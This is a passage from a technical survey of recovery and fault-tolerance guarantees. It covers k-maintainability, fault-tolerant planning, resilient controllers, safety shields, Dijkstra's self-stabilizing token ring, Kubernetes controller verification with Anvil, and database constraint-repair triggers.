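No k-maintaining policy provides a guarantee while outside events keep interrupting it. This matters more the longer the system has to wait for a pause of k steps. If the wait is too long, the designer can hold some events back or look for a guarantee that tolerates some interference.

### How long the wait for a pause is

Suppose that each step is a disturbance with probability p, whatever happened before. Let Wⱼ be the expected number of steps until j undisturbed steps have occurred in a row. The system first needs j − 1 undisturbed steps in a row, which take Wⱼ₋₁ steps on average, and then one more. With probability p, that last step is a disturbance and the count starts again. Therefore Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ + 1 + pWⱼ. Since W₀ = 0, it follows that

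Wₖ = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p

This is an upper bound on the expected time to return to E. After k undisturbed steps in a row, the policy is guaranteed to have reached E, but it may well get there sooner, because most states are fewer than k steps from E and an event rarely undoes all the agent's work.

The two-buffer system, where the agent has to keep buffer 1 empty and k is 6, shows how large the difference can be. The last column of the table assumes that both buffers start full, that the agent moves an object whenever it can and otherwise processes one, and that an arrival takes up a step with probability p whenever buffer 1 has room.

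| p | Expected wait for six undisturbed steps | Expected steps until buffer 1 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 126.0 | 48.0 |

The wait grows exponentially with k. For k = 10, it is about 19 steps if p = 0.1 but 2,046 steps if p = 0.5. Reducing k by a step or two therefore shortens the wait most when events are frequent.

None of these figures apply to an opponent who can time each event to undo a repair just before it is finished.

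### Holding events back

Nakamura and colleagues suggest admitting only one outside event every k × t units of time, where t is the longest a step can take. This is often far more cautious than necessary.

In the two-buffer system, the rule allows one object every six steps. But if both buffers are empty when an object arrives, the agent moves it to buffer 2 and processes it, so both are empty again after two steps. The gatekeeper can therefore admit an object every two steps, three times the rule's rate. A faster rate could not last long, because the agent needs two actions for each object.

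The rule is so cautious because it uses a value of k calculated for a system without a gatekeeper. The agent needs six steps only from states such as (3, 3). The system can reach those states from (0, 0) only if objects arrive in quick succession, which the gatekeeper prevents.

A better rule considers only the states that a single event can reach from E. Let r be the largest number of steps the policy needs to return to E from any of these states. If the system starts in E and the policy's own actions never take it out of E, a gap of r steps between events is enough, because the system is back in E before each event. In the two-buffer system, a single arrival leads from E to a state with one object in buffer 1, and the agent needs at most two steps to return to E. If each buffer had room for twenty objects, k would be 40, but r would still be 2.

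The original rule can also mislead a designer who starts from the required rate of events. If the system has to accept an object every two steps, a designer following the rule would look for a 2-maintaining policy. No such policy exists, because the smallest possible k is 6, yet the ordinary policy handles this rate.

Throttling requires control over when events take effect, and it may only move the problem elsewhere. For example, a gatekeeper can keep an inbox empty by holding back customers' messages, but the customers still have to wait.

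### Allowing a few events in each window

Nakamura and colleagues also proposed a guarantee that allows some events during the repair. A set of start states is **(k, l)-supportable** if there is a policy under which, from every state in the closure, every trajectory with at most l exogenous actions among its next k transitions reaches E by the k-th transition. Here k counts all transitions, including exogenous actions.

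If l = 0, the window contains no events, and the definition amounts to k-maintainability, as long as the policy has an action in every closure state outside E. If l = k, every transition in the window may be an event. Nakamura and colleagues state that a set is stabilizable exactly when it is (m, m)-supportable for some m and the system can never get stuck.

Any k-maintaining policy also tolerates l events in a window of at least (l + 1) × k transitions. The events divide the agent's steps into at most l + 1 runs. If every run had fewer than k steps, the runs and events together would make up at most (l + 1)(k − 1) + l transitions, one fewer than (l + 1) × k. So at least one run has at least k steps, and the agent reaches E during it.

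Supportability is useful when a window shorter than the one this general argument gives is enough. In the two-buffer system, the argument gives a window of twelve transitions for one arrival, but nine are enough. Each arrival adds only three transitions: the arrival itself, one move and one processing step. The shortest window that tolerates l arrivals has 6 + 3l transitions. No policy can guarantee a shorter one, because an arrival can always occur just before the agent would have emptied buffer 1, which gives the agent another object to move and process.

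Arrivals must therefore make up less than a third of the transitions in the window. If they make up exactly a third, the system can repeat the cycle described earlier, and buffer 1 never becomes empty.

A program can check a given policy by working out whether the system can still avoid E from each state, for each number of remaining transitions and events. This takes time roughly proportional to k × (l + 1) times the size of the system. Nakamura and colleagues do not give an algorithm for finding a policy.

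### A total budget of faults

Planning researchers have instead studied a limit on the total number of disturbances. In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) observe that much of the uncertainty in real systems comes from rare errors in actions that normally work. They give each action one primary effect, its normal result, and any number of secondary effects, which are failures. A plan is n-fault-tolerant if it reaches the goal in every execution with at most n failures. Their example is a twin-engine aircraft, which can recover from the failure of one engine but perhaps not both.

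To find such a plan, one can add a count of failures so far to the state and allow another failure only while the count is below n. An ordinary algorithm can then search for a plan that reaches the goal whatever the outcomes. The enlarged system has n + 1 copies of each original state.

For n = 1, Jensen and colleagues also developed an algorithm that builds a main plan and a separate recovery plan. It extends the recovery plan only when the main plan cannot grow without it. The resulting plan may be longer than necessary. In one of their examples, it takes up to four steps, although three would do. But the separation helps when a failure puts the system in a state far from the main plan, as often happened in their tests on realistic systems.

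Domshlak (2013), in a paper also called *Fault Tolerant Planning*, gives the example of a robot that has to drive across a map and may get a flat tyre on some of the roads. It starts without a spare, but two places along safe roads have one spare each. To tolerate one flat tyre, the robot picks up a spare on its way. To tolerate two, it first makes a detour to collect the other spare.

If every action has at least one normal result, the robot does not need to count failures. Suppose a plan chooses different actions in the same state after one failure and after two. The action chosen after one failure also works after two, because fewer failures can still follow. Domshlak uses this argument to show that if an n-fault-tolerant plan exists, so does one that depends only on the current state.

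Finding a fault-tolerant plan is PSPACE-complete when variables describe the states, n is fixed, and each action has only one normal result. This is no harder in the worst case than planning without failures. If actions can have two normal results instead, the problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

A total budget suits a task that ends, such as a flight or a drive. If a task goes on indefinitely, failures eventually exceed any fixed budget. In k-maintainability, the count restarts after every event, so the number of events has no limit.

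This makes k-maintainability stricter in another respect, because the agent must be able to recover however many events have occurred. A robot that can run out of spare tyres cannot k-maintain its goal for any k, since enough flat tyres would leave it stranded, but it can still have a plan that tolerates two. Conversely, for any n, a k-maintaining policy reaches E within (n + 1) × k transitions if at most n events occur.

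Replanning during execution can also renew the budget. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* (2013) combines plans for a bounded number of faults with continual planning. Pineda and colleagues report that this can give nearly optimal results even when more faults occur than the plan allowed for. But a new plan can help only if earlier faults have not already led to a dead end.

### Surviving as many disturbances as possible

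A designer can ask for the policy that survives the most disturbances instead of choosing a budget in advance. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada introduced this approach for games in which the controller must avoid unsafe states. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann extended it to many other goals, including visiting E infinitely often, in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017).

In these games, a disturbance may override any of the controller's moves. The model specifies where a disturbance can lead but not how often disturbances occur. The resilience of a state is the number of disturbances needed to make even the best controller fail from there. This number may be finite. From other states, the controller survives any finite number of disturbances but may fail if they never stop. From still others, it succeeds even if they never stop.

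Suppose the goal is to visit E infinitely often, every outside event counts as a disturbance, and the policy has an action in every state, which may be to wait. The policy then maintains E, as defined earlier, if it succeeds after any finite number of disturbances, because an undisturbed run must reach E from every state in the closure. It stabilizes the system, also as defined earlier, if it succeeds even with infinitely many disturbances.

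This approach adds most for states with finite resilience, because they all count as failures under k-maintainability. In the six-state system with the added outside event from c to f, no policy maintains the goal. The long route through c and d is still safer than the shortcut through f, because it takes two events to move the system into the dead end g from the long route and only one from the shortcut.

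The algorithm of Neider and colleagues finds this out by working backwards from the states where the controller fails without any disturbance:

1. The dead end g has resilience 0.
2. A disturbance can lead from f to g, so f has resilience 1.
3. A disturbance can lead from c to f, so c has resilience 2.
4. From b, the agent has to go to c or f. The better choice is c, so b also has resilience 2.
5. No disturbance can occur in d or h, and the agent can stay in h, so no number of disturbances makes the agent fail from either state.

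In general, the algorithm alternates between following disturbances backwards and solving an ordinary game to find the states from which the controller must either fail or enter a state whose resilience is already known. The number of games it solves is at most proportional to the number of states, so finding the most resilient controller is not much harder than finding one that works without disturbances. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) studies the same problem for systems with infinitely many states, such as programs with a stack of unlimited height.

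### Budgets that restart after a recovery

For a long-running system, a limit on the number of faults may be more useful if the count restarts after each recovery. In *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012) require a controller to survive any number of groups of up to n faults, as long as the system has time to recover between groups. They call faults "dense" if they occur before the system has recovered from earlier ones.

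The table compares the two kinds of budget for a twenty-hour flight on which a component fails every ten hours on average and a repair takes 36 seconds. It shows the chance that the faults exceed each budget.

| Number of faults tolerated | In total | Before each recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0000002% |

The difference is so large because a second failure has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring during the repair of the first. This assumes that failures are independent. If one cause damages several components at once, a dense group of faults is much more likely than calculated.

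Huang and colleagues describe the requirement as a game with two stages. In the first stage, the controller must stay in a set G of good states. The first fault starts the second stage, in which the controller must return to G even if the opponent causes up to n faults, counting the first. The algorithm starts with all states in which the system has not permanently failed. It removes those from which the controller cannot win this game and repeats the check on the smaller set until no more states are removed. From every remaining state, the controller can get back to a state where it can survive another n faults.

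The last condition rules out systems that use up their spare parts. Suppose 2n + 1 computers vote on each result. The majority is still right after n of them fail, but without repairs, one more failure may make it wrong. The controller therefore has to bring failed computers back into use as well as outvote them.

The algorithm takes time at most proportional to n × the number of good states × the size of the system. In one test with eight processors and eight memory modules, it took 135 seconds.

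Unlike (k, l)-supportability, this requirement does not limit how many faults can occur in a fixed-length window. Two faults that occur close together still belong to different groups if the system recovers between them. The requirement also differs from k-maintainability because it allows the system to fail permanently if more than n faults occur before it recovers.

Some failures cannot be repaired in time. In *Resilience of Systems under Maximum Component Deviations*, Hammer, Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest sets of components that can keep a service running while all others are unavailable. In one of their examples, a hospital scanner has to save each scan in at least one of two databases. If the scanner sends its data directly to both, the scan can still be saved when either one fails. If the data must pass through a controller and the main database to reach the backup, neither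 copy can be saved when the main database fails. The analysis includes no recovery time because the remaining components have to provide the service throughout.

### Shields that correct another system

The guarantees so far concern an agent that repairs damage done by its environment. A shield is a program placed between another system and the outside world that checks the system's outputs and immediately replaces any that would break a given safety rule. The rule therefore always holds, but for a while the shield determines the outputs instead of the system.

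*Shield Synthesis* (2015), by Bloem and colleagues, introduced k-stabilizing shields, which must return control to the system within k steps of an error. The k-step limit therefore applies to restoring the system's control over its own outputs, not to restoring the safety rule.

Such a shield does not always exist. The paper gives an example of a rule that a system can satisfy but for which no finite k works. If a search fails for one value of k, the designer cannot tell whether a larger value would work. The paper therefore proposes first looking for a shield that hands back control in finite time, without fixing k in advance. If there is one, the designer can measure its k and then try smaller values until no shield exists for the value tried.

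Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, could not build k-stabilizing shields for a case study on planning missions for unmanned aircraft. One reason such shields can be impossible is that they must recover no matter what the system does next. If no shield can guarantee recovery within k steps, an admissible shield relies on the system's cooperation and is designed to recover as soon as possible. It can also handle further errors during recovery, which would restart the count in k-maintainability.

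### Recovery while the environment keeps acting

*Resilience of Graph Transformation Systems* (Özkan, 2023) studies systems whose states are graphs, such as networks in which connections can appear and disappear. Separate sets of rules describe how the system and the environment change the graph. An automaton specifies when each can act, so the environment can keep acting during a recovery. The paper uses temporal logic to express the requirement that a safety condition hold again within a given time after interference.

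Since the graphs can grow without limit, a program may be unable to check these requirements. Özkan therefore also considers a simpler question, which is whether there is a number k such that the system can get from any bad graph it reaches to a safe one in at most k steps. Özkan proves that a program can answer this question for certain classes of systems, including some with infinitely many possible graphs.

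The word "can" makes this guarantee weaker than it may seem. The guarantee requires only that one sequence of at most k steps leads to a safe graph, even if other sequences do not or the environment takes some of the steps. In the garden example, a dry garden would pass this test because rain can water it, although the gardener cannot. The two-buffer system would also pass, although arrivals can keep buffer 1 from ever emptying.

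Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience*, require recovery by a fixed deadline. In their definition of **(n, a, b)-resilience**, an opponent chooses up to n disruptions during the first a units of time, and the system then has b more units without disruptions to reach its goal. The system can make a new plan after each disruption, but every plan must meet the same deadline, a + b, and avoid certain critical states.

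Their example is a researcher travelling from Frankfurt to a conference in Dubrovnik. A flight may be delayed, or the organizers may change the time of the main event. The researcher needs a first plan that works without disruptions and leaves time for a good new plan after any disruption.

Ban Kirigin and colleagues reserve the last b units for recovery because many systems would fail if disruptions could occur right up to the deadline. Their definition combines a total budget with an undisturbed period, like the window in k-maintainability. But this period comes at a known time, and an earlier disruption does not postpone the deadline.

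For fixed n, a and b, and under some restrictions on the system, deciding whether a resilient plan exists is complete for the class Σᴾ₂ₙ₊₁. For n = 0, this class is NP, which contains problems where a short piece of evidence, here a plan, can confirm a "yes" answer. For n = 1, the problem is to decide whether there is a plan such that, for every disruption, there is a new plan that works. Each further disruption adds another "for every" and "there is", so the problem probably gets harder each time.

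Domshlak's problem, by contrast, stays in NP for any fixed number n of failures if all executions are reasonably short. There, each action's description lists its possible failures, so a plan that covers every combination of up to n failures is still short enough to write down and check. In the model of Ban Kirigin and colleagues, a single rule can describe exponentially many disruptions, so a complete list of responses may be far too long to write down and check.

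The table compares the assumptions and costs of these guarantees. The costs are for finding a policy or plan unless the table states otherwise.

| Guarantee | Disturbances allowed | What it promises | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-maintainability | any number | E within k steps once they pause | k × size of the system |
| (k, l)-supportability | at most l in the next k transitions | E within those k transitions | about k × (l + 1) × size to check a given policy |
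| n-fault tolerance | at most n in total | the goal is reached | PSPACE-complete for fixed n, with variables and one normal result per action |
| Optimal resilience | no assumed frequency | success despite as many as possible | a number of ordinary games proportional to the number of states |
| Resilience to dense faults | at most n before each recovery | no permanent failure, and recovery after each group | n × number of good states × size |
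| k-stabilizing shield | errors by the shielded system | the rule always holds, and the system regains control within k steps | may be impossible for every k |
| Bounded resilience of graph systems | whatever the model allows | a safe graph is reachable within a bounded number of steps | a program can check it for some infinite systems |
| (n, a, b)-resilience | at most n, all in the first a time units | the goal by time a + b | Σᴾ₂ₙ₊₁-complete for fixed n, a and b |

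## Recovery guarantees in fault-tolerant software

Since the 1970s, designers of computer networks have had to choose between strict invariants and recovery guarantees. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, Dijkstra (1974) describes the usual design of the time, which enforced a strict invariant. The designer defines certain system states as legitimate. Before a process takes a step that might lead out of them, it tests whether the step is allowed and waits if it is not.

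These tests do not help if the system is already in an illegitimate state, for example after a memory error. In all the distributed designs Dijkstra knew, the system could then remain in illegitimate states forever, and usually did. He called a system self-stabilizing if it never gets stuck and reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever part moves next. As far as he knew, it had been an open question for more than a year whether any interesting system had this property.

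### Dijkstra's token ring

Dijkstra's example is a ring of machines numbered 0 to N. Only one machine at a time should have a token, which might be permission to use a shared printer. Each machine stores a number from 0 to K − 1, where K is greater than N, and can read only its own number and those of its two neighbours. Whether it has a token depends on its own number and that of its left neighbour, which for machine 0 is machine N:

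- Machine 0 has a token if the two numbers are equal. When it moves, it adds 1 to its number, or returns to 0 if the number was K − 1.
- Any other machine has a token if the two numbers differ. When it moves, it copies its left neighbour's number.

Only a machine with a token can move. If several machines have one, an imaginary opponent that Dijkstra calls a daemon chooses which moves next. The legitimate states are those with exactly one token.

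There is always at least one token, because if machines 1 to N have none, all the numbers are equal and machine 0 has one. A machine that moves loses its token and can give one only to its right neighbour, so the number of tokens never rises. Once there is a single token, it travels round the ring forever.

Suppose there are four machines, K is 4, and an error has left the numbers 0, 2, 1, 0. Every machine then has a token. One possible run is:

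| Move | Numbers of machines 0 to 3 | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 3 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Machine 0 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Machine 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 |
| Machine 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Machine 0 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

Three moves are enough for recovery here, but the daemon can delay it. If the machines move in the order 0, 3, 2, 1 three times and then machine 3 moves again, the ring has more than one token until that thirteenth move. No starting state or order of moves takes longer in this ring.

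Recovery is certain because only machine 0 creates new numbers, while the others copy. Machines 1 to 3 hold at most three different numbers, so at least one of the four possible numbers is missing from them. They must eventually stop copying unless machine 0 moves, so machine 0 eventually reaches a missing number. It then cannot move again until machine 3 has the same number, which can happen only after machines 1 and 2 have copied it. All four numbers are then equal, and only machine 0 has a token.

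This argument fails if K is too small. If K is 2, the four machines start with 0, 1, 0, 1, and the daemon repeatedly chooses machines 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, there are always three tokens.

*Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control*, an earlier manuscript by Dijkstra (1973), explains why one machine needs a different rule. Suppose four identical machines form a ring, and each starts with the same number as the machine opposite. If the daemon always moves one machine and then the opposite one, both make the same change. Whenever one machine has a token after such a pair of moves, the opposite machine has one too, so the ring never settles on a single token.

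### The ring as a maintenance goal

Baral and colleagues compare self-stabilization with k-maintainability, matching the legitimate states to E and the machines' moves to the agent's actions. In Dijkstra's definition, the daemon chooses which token holder moves next, and the system has to recover whatever the daemon chooses. Baral and colleagues compare the policy to this choice, but it is more accurate to treat the machines' rules as the policy and the daemon's choice as an uncertain outcome.

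For the ring of four machines with K = 4, the smallest k is 13 if the daemon chooses which machine moves. If a policy could choose, it would need at most two moves from any state. Machine 1 would copy machine 0 if their numbers differ, and then machine 2 would copy machine 1 if theirs differ.

Another difference is that every state counts as a start state, so the closure contains all states. The designer does not have to list the outside events that might occur, because the system recovers from any corruption of the stored numbers. However, no state can be a dead end. The six-state system described earlier could not be self-stabilizing, because no action leads out of g. The guarantee also assumes that the rules themselves survive the error.

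Each machine also has access to much less information than an agent whose policy depends on the whole state. A machine with a token cannot detect whether another machine on the far side of the ring also has one, so it cannot determine whether anything needs repair. Baral and colleagues' algorithms do not produce policies for agents with such a limited view, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

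Dijkstra requires every move from a legitimate state to lead to another legitimate state, but a k-maintaining policy may leave E and return, like the agent that repeatedly cleans a room and makes it dirty again.

### Closure and convergence

Self-stabilization covers every possible corruption, which is often more than a designer needs. Arora and Gouda (1993), in *Closure and convergence*, define what it means for a program to tolerate only a chosen class of faults. Their definition uses two sets of states, the legal states S and a larger set T that includes them:

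- **Closure:** the program's own steps never lead out of S or out of T, and faults never lead out of T.
- **Convergence:** once faults stop, the program eventually reaches S from any state in T.

If T contains every state, the program recovers from any starting state, as in Dijkstra's definition. In k-maintainability, T corresponds to the policy's closure, S to E, and faults to exogenous actions. For the policy that takes the long route in the six-state system, T is {b, c, d, h} and S is {h}.

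Convergence does not require recovery within a fixed number of steps k. For a program with several processes, Arora and Gouda assume only that a process that is always ready to act eventually gets a turn. Suppose one process repairs a fault in a single step while another updates a clock. The repair is certain to happen, but the clock may tick any number of times first.

### Masking, fail-safe and nonmasking tolerance

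A program may have to do more than recover. Arora and Kulkarni (1998), in *Detectors and Correctors*, divide a specification into safety, which says what must never happen, and liveness, which says what must eventually happen. For the token ring, safety might mean that two machines never have a token at once, and liveness that every machine gets a token again and again. Arora and Kulkarni define three grades of tolerance by how much of the specification survives a fault:

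| Grade | Never two tokens, even after a fault | Every machine eventually gets its turns |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | yes | yes |
| Fail-safe | yes | not guaranteed |
| Nonmasking | not guaranteed during recovery | yes |

Dijkstra's ring is nonmasking. After an error, two machines may use the printer at once and spoil each other's pages, but this eventually stops. A fail-safe ring might instead lose its only token, and then no machine could print again.

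k-maintainability is a nonmasking guarantee with a limit on the length of the repair, whereas a strict invariant is a safety requirement. No program can be fail-safe against a fault that itself breaks the safety requirement, just as no agent can keep the inbox always empty when messages may arrive.

All three definitions assume that only finitely many faults occur, because endless faults could prevent any progress. Arora and Kulkarni remark that in practice faults need only stop for long enough. This is close to a window of non-interference, but without a fixed length.

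They also show that fail-safe programs need detectors, nonmasking programs need correctors, and masking programs need both. A detector checks whether a condition holds, as a watchdog program or an error-detecting code does. A corrector also restores the condition if it is false, for example by taking a majority vote or returning to a saved state.

### Adding tolerance automatically

In 2000, Kulkarni and Arora presented algorithms that add any of the three grades to an existing program. The program must already work correctly when no faults occur, and the algorithms may not introduce new behavior in that case. They may remove some of the program's normal states, but they cannot add steps between those that remain.

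According to *Automated Synthesis of Multitolerance* (Kulkarni and Ebnenasir, 2004), all three algorithms take polynomial time in the number of states if every process can read and write all variables in a single step. The fail-safe algorithm removes states from the set of normal states only if faults alone could lead from some of them to a safety violation. The nonmasking algorithm adds steps that lead from other states back to the normal ones.

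Adding nonmasking fault tolerance is easier than building a k-maintaining policy because a program that can overwrite all its variables can return to a normal state in one step. An agent in the physical world can use only the actions available to it, so k-CONTROL has to search for a sequence of them that avoids dead ends.

The problem is much harder for distributed programs, in which each process can read and write only some of the variables. Kulkarni and Arora proved that adding masking tolerance to these programs is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm probably does not exist. Their algorithms take exponential time in this case.

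Kulkarni and Ebnenasir proved in *The Complexity of Adding Failsafe Fault-Tolerance* that adding fail-safe tolerance is also NP-hard, although it had been expected to be easier because it requires no recovery. Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir (2014) proved the same for nonmasking tolerance in *On the hardness of adding nonmasking fault tolerance*. Their proof uses the special case of making an existing program self-stabilizing.

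The problem is difficult because a process must act the same way in states it cannot tell apart. Suppose a process can read variable a but not variable b. If it changes a from 0 to 1 when b is 0, it must also do so when b is 1, even if the change repairs one state and damages the other. An algorithm therefore cannot choose the best step for each state separately.

Kulkarni and Ebnenasir also identify a class of programs and specifications for which adding fail-safe tolerance takes only polynomial time. This class covers some common problems, such as getting several machines to agree on a value even if some of them send false messages.

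Combining grades of tolerance can be hard even if every process can read all the program's variables. Kulkarni and Ebnenasir show that adding fail-safe tolerance for one class of faults and nonmasking tolerance for another is NP-complete. This surprised them, because adding both for the same class amounts to masking tolerance and takes only polynomial time. Part of the reason may be that faults of both classes can lead to the same state. The program then has to avoid that state or find a step that is safe enough for one class and leads to recovery for the other.

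### A condition that holds during recovery

Dolev and Herman combined recovery with a safety requirement in *Superstabilizing Protocols for Dynamic Distributed Systems* (1997). A superstabilizing program is self-stabilizing, so it recovers from any corruption. In addition, if the network changes while the system is in a legitimate state, for example because a machine joins or leaves, a chosen condition called the passage predicate holds throughout the recovery.

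For the token ring, the passage predicate might be that no two machines have a token at once. Suppose the numbers are 2, 2, 1, 1, so only machine 2 has a token. If a new machine with the number 0 joins between machines 0 and 1, the numbers become 2, 0, 2, 1, 1, and three machines have tokens. But if the new machine copies its left neighbour's number before it joins, there is still only one token. This works anywhere else in the ring too, provided K is large enough for the longer ring.

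Researchers also measure how long such a program takes to recover from a single change in a legitimate state. This recovery may take much less time than recovery from an arbitrary state, as in the two-buffer system after a single arrival.

A designer can add a similar requirement to k-maintainability by excluding the states that violate the chosen condition. In k-CONTROL, the designer does this by starting those states' counters at k. The algorithm then looks for a policy that restores E within k steps and never lets the system enter an excluded state, even during a repair.

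### Controllers that keep a cluster in its declared state

Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of computers, uses repeated repair on a large scale. An operator declares a desired state, such as three servers with a certain configuration. A program called a controller compares the cluster with this description and changes the cluster until it matches, a process engineers call reconciliation.

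A controller should be able to do this from any state of the cluster, but a badly timed crash can expose a mistake. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving a controller for ZooKeeper, a service that distributed programs use to coordinate their work. The controller first creates a network service, then a configuration, then the servers. If it crashes after creating the network service, it checks only whether that service exists when it restarts. Because the service exists, the controller skips the configuration as well, and does so every time it runs.

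In the terms used earlier, the crash is an exogenous action that leads to a state from which this policy never reaches E, although a better policy could. Sun and colleagues report that testing tools had found 70 bugs, across 16 popular controllers, that kept the cluster from ever matching its description. These were 69% of all the bugs the tools found.

To rule out such bugs, they define a property called eventually stable reconciliation:

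∀d. □(□desire(d) → ◇□match(d))

desire(d) means that d is the current description of the desired state, and match(d) means that the cluster matches d. The formula requires that if the description stops changing, the cluster eventually matches it and stays matched forever. If the description keeps changing, the formula requires nothing.

In k-maintainability, E is usually fixed and outside events move the system out of E. Here, a new description can make the condition false without any change in the cluster. The earlier definition can cover this case if the state includes the current description and E contains the states in which the cluster matches that description.

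### What Anvil assumes and proves

Anvil is a framework for writing controllers and proving, with computer-checked proofs, that they satisfy this property. It models two kinds of faults, controller crashes and failed requests. Any number of faults may occur, but they must eventually stop, because a controller that kept crashing forever might never finish its work. Sun and colleagues decided against assuming a single crash because that would make the guarantee too weak.

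The proof also assumes that any action that remains possible eventually happens, so that a message does not wait in the network forever. One of Kubernetes' built-in controllers may also interfere by repeatedly updating the same record as the controller under test, causing that controller's updates to keep failing. Anvil assumes that the built-in controller eventually pauses until the controller under test has made a successful update.

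The proof first shows that the environment eventually becomes stable, with no more faults, conflicts or changes to the description. It then shows that in a stable environment the controller reaches the desired state from any state earlier events could have produced. This resembles k-maintainability, except that it assumes a stable environment instead of a window of k steps.

Old requests make the first part harder to prove. A controller may send a request based on one description and then crash, and the operator may then change the description. The old request could still arrive and undo some of the new work, so the proof has to show that all such requests eventually leave the network.

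Sun and colleagues used Anvil to build controllers for ZooKeeper, for RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs, and for FluentBit, which collects logs and measurements:

| Controller | Lines of program code | Lines of proof | Lines taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper | 1,134 | 8,352 | 950 |
| RabbitMQ | 1,598 | 7,228 | 548 |
| FluentBit | 1,208 | 8,395 | 828 |

Each controller took about two and a half person-months to write and verify. Proving the main property took about two person-months for ZooKeeper and about two person-weeks for the other two. The team worked out its method during the ZooKeeper proof. A laptop can check each controller's proofs in under three minutes.

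### The bugs that the proofs exposed

While verifying the ZooKeeper controller, the team found that a crash during a change in the number of servers could block all further progress. This led them to a similar bug in the widely used controller on which they had based theirs. Earlier researchers had tested that controller extensively by injecting faults, but had missed the bug because it occurs only with particular timing and a particular workload.

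A bug in the RabbitMQ controller shows why the match has to last. The controller could give the same name to the network services of two RabbitMQ clusters. It then kept changing the shared record to suit each cluster in turn. Each cluster's record was therefore repeatedly correct, which is all that □◇ would require, but never stayed correct. The team found the bug because they could not prove ◇□match(d).

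The team also proved a strict invariant for RabbitMQ, that the controller never reduces the number of servers, because doing so could lose data. Eventually stable reconciliation alone would allow a controller to remove servers and add them back on the way to the desired state. The first version of the controller broke the invariant. If an operator deleted one description and declared another with fewer servers, the controller could shrink the old group before Kubernetes had removed it. The corrected version waits for Kubernetes to remove the old group.

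After completing the proofs, the team ran 993 functional tests and 854 crash tests on the three controllers. They found one more bug, in the ZooKeeper controller, because the proof had relied on a description of ZooKeeper's interface that left out what happens when ZooKeeper is misconfigured. The proofs also do not cover conflicts with custom controllers that are missing from Anvil's model.

### No limit on the time to recover

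Sun and colleagues set no limit on how long reconciliation may take, so that the same property can apply to many different controllers. They argue that a controller cannot know whether the current description is final, so it has to work towards each description and will succeed if that description lasts long enough.

But "long enough" may keep growing. Suppose a controller waits before acting: one minute after the first change of description, two after the second, four after the third, and so on. It satisfies the formula because every wait ends. Yet if the operator changes the description once a day, the waits eventually exceed a day and the controller stops keeping up. If waiting counts as a step, a k-step guarantee would rule this out for any fixed k. As with □◇f, no one can tell from a finite record that a controller has violated eventually stable reconciliation.

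However, k-maintainability does not by itself require the match to last, so the designer would also have to forbid actions that lead out of E.

Sun (2025) extended this work in a dissertation that represents controllers the same way for both formal verification and testing. Another approach prevents some of the intermediate states from which controllers have trouble recovering. *Garen* (2026) examines 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and finds that many remain unresolved. Developers often reject proposed fixes because they would slow the system or break compatibility with older software.

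Garen instead makes each reconciliation all-or-nothing, so a crash like the one in the ZooKeeper example should no longer leave a network service without its configuration. FriendliAI, the company behind Garen, reports in *Rethinking AI Inference Kubernetes Cluster Consistency with Atomic State Reconciliation* (2026) that the system resolved 18 previously unfixed bugs with less than 3% overhead. In effect, Garen adds a strict invariant (no reconciliation is ever left half done) to a system that still has to recover whenever the operator declares a new state.

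## Agents told to keep a condition true

Long before Kubernetes existed, database designers chose between preventing inconsistent states and repairing them. Nakamura and colleagues use a small company database to show that triggers can serve as a maintenance policy.

### A deletion and its repair

The database has two tables. Employee lists each employee's number, name, salary and department, and Dept lists each department with the employee number of its manager. Two rules have to hold:

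- Every employee's department appears in Dept.
- Every department's manager appears in Employee as a member of that department.

E contains the states in which both rules hold. The exogenous actions are users' deletions from Employee. If the deleted employee managed a department, the trigger deletes that department and everyone else in it.

Suppose Ana manages Sales, where Ben also works, and Chloe manages Support, where she works alone. A user deletes Ana:

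| | Employee | Dept | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Ana (Sales), Ben (Sales), Chloe (Support) | Sales: Ana; Support: Chloe | none |
| The user deletes Ana | Ben (Sales), Chloe (Support) | Sales: Ana; Support: Chloe | the manager of Sales is not an employee |
| The trigger deletes Sales | Ben (Sales), Chloe (Support) | Support: Chloe | Ben's department does not exist |
| The trigger deletes Ben | Chloe (Support) | Support: Chloe | none |

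If each deletion counts as a step, this repair takes two steps, but k has to be large enough for every state in the closure. Users might delete both Ana and Chloe before the trigger runs, and the trigger would then have to delete Sales, Support and Ben. In general, the smallest k for this trigger is the number of employees at the start. In the worst case, users delete every manager, and the trigger has to delete one department for each missing manager, plus all the remaining employees.

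The trigger reacts to an event, whereas a policy as defined earlier reacts to the current state. The difference matters only when the trigger fails to finish. Suppose the system crashes after deleting Sales and loses track of the unfinished work. Ben's record stays in the database without a department, because no new deletion sets off the trigger. A rule that looked for employees without a department would find Ben after the restart. Databases usually avoid the problem by treating the user's update and the trigger's changes as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all.

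### Invariance and maintenance as aims

In *Deriving Production Rules for Constraint Maintenance*, Ceri and Widom write that database systems traditionally protect constraints by cancelling any transaction that produces an inconsistent state, or by forbidding or modifying operations that might produce one. They propose instead to let the inconsistency occur and use production rules to detect and repair it.

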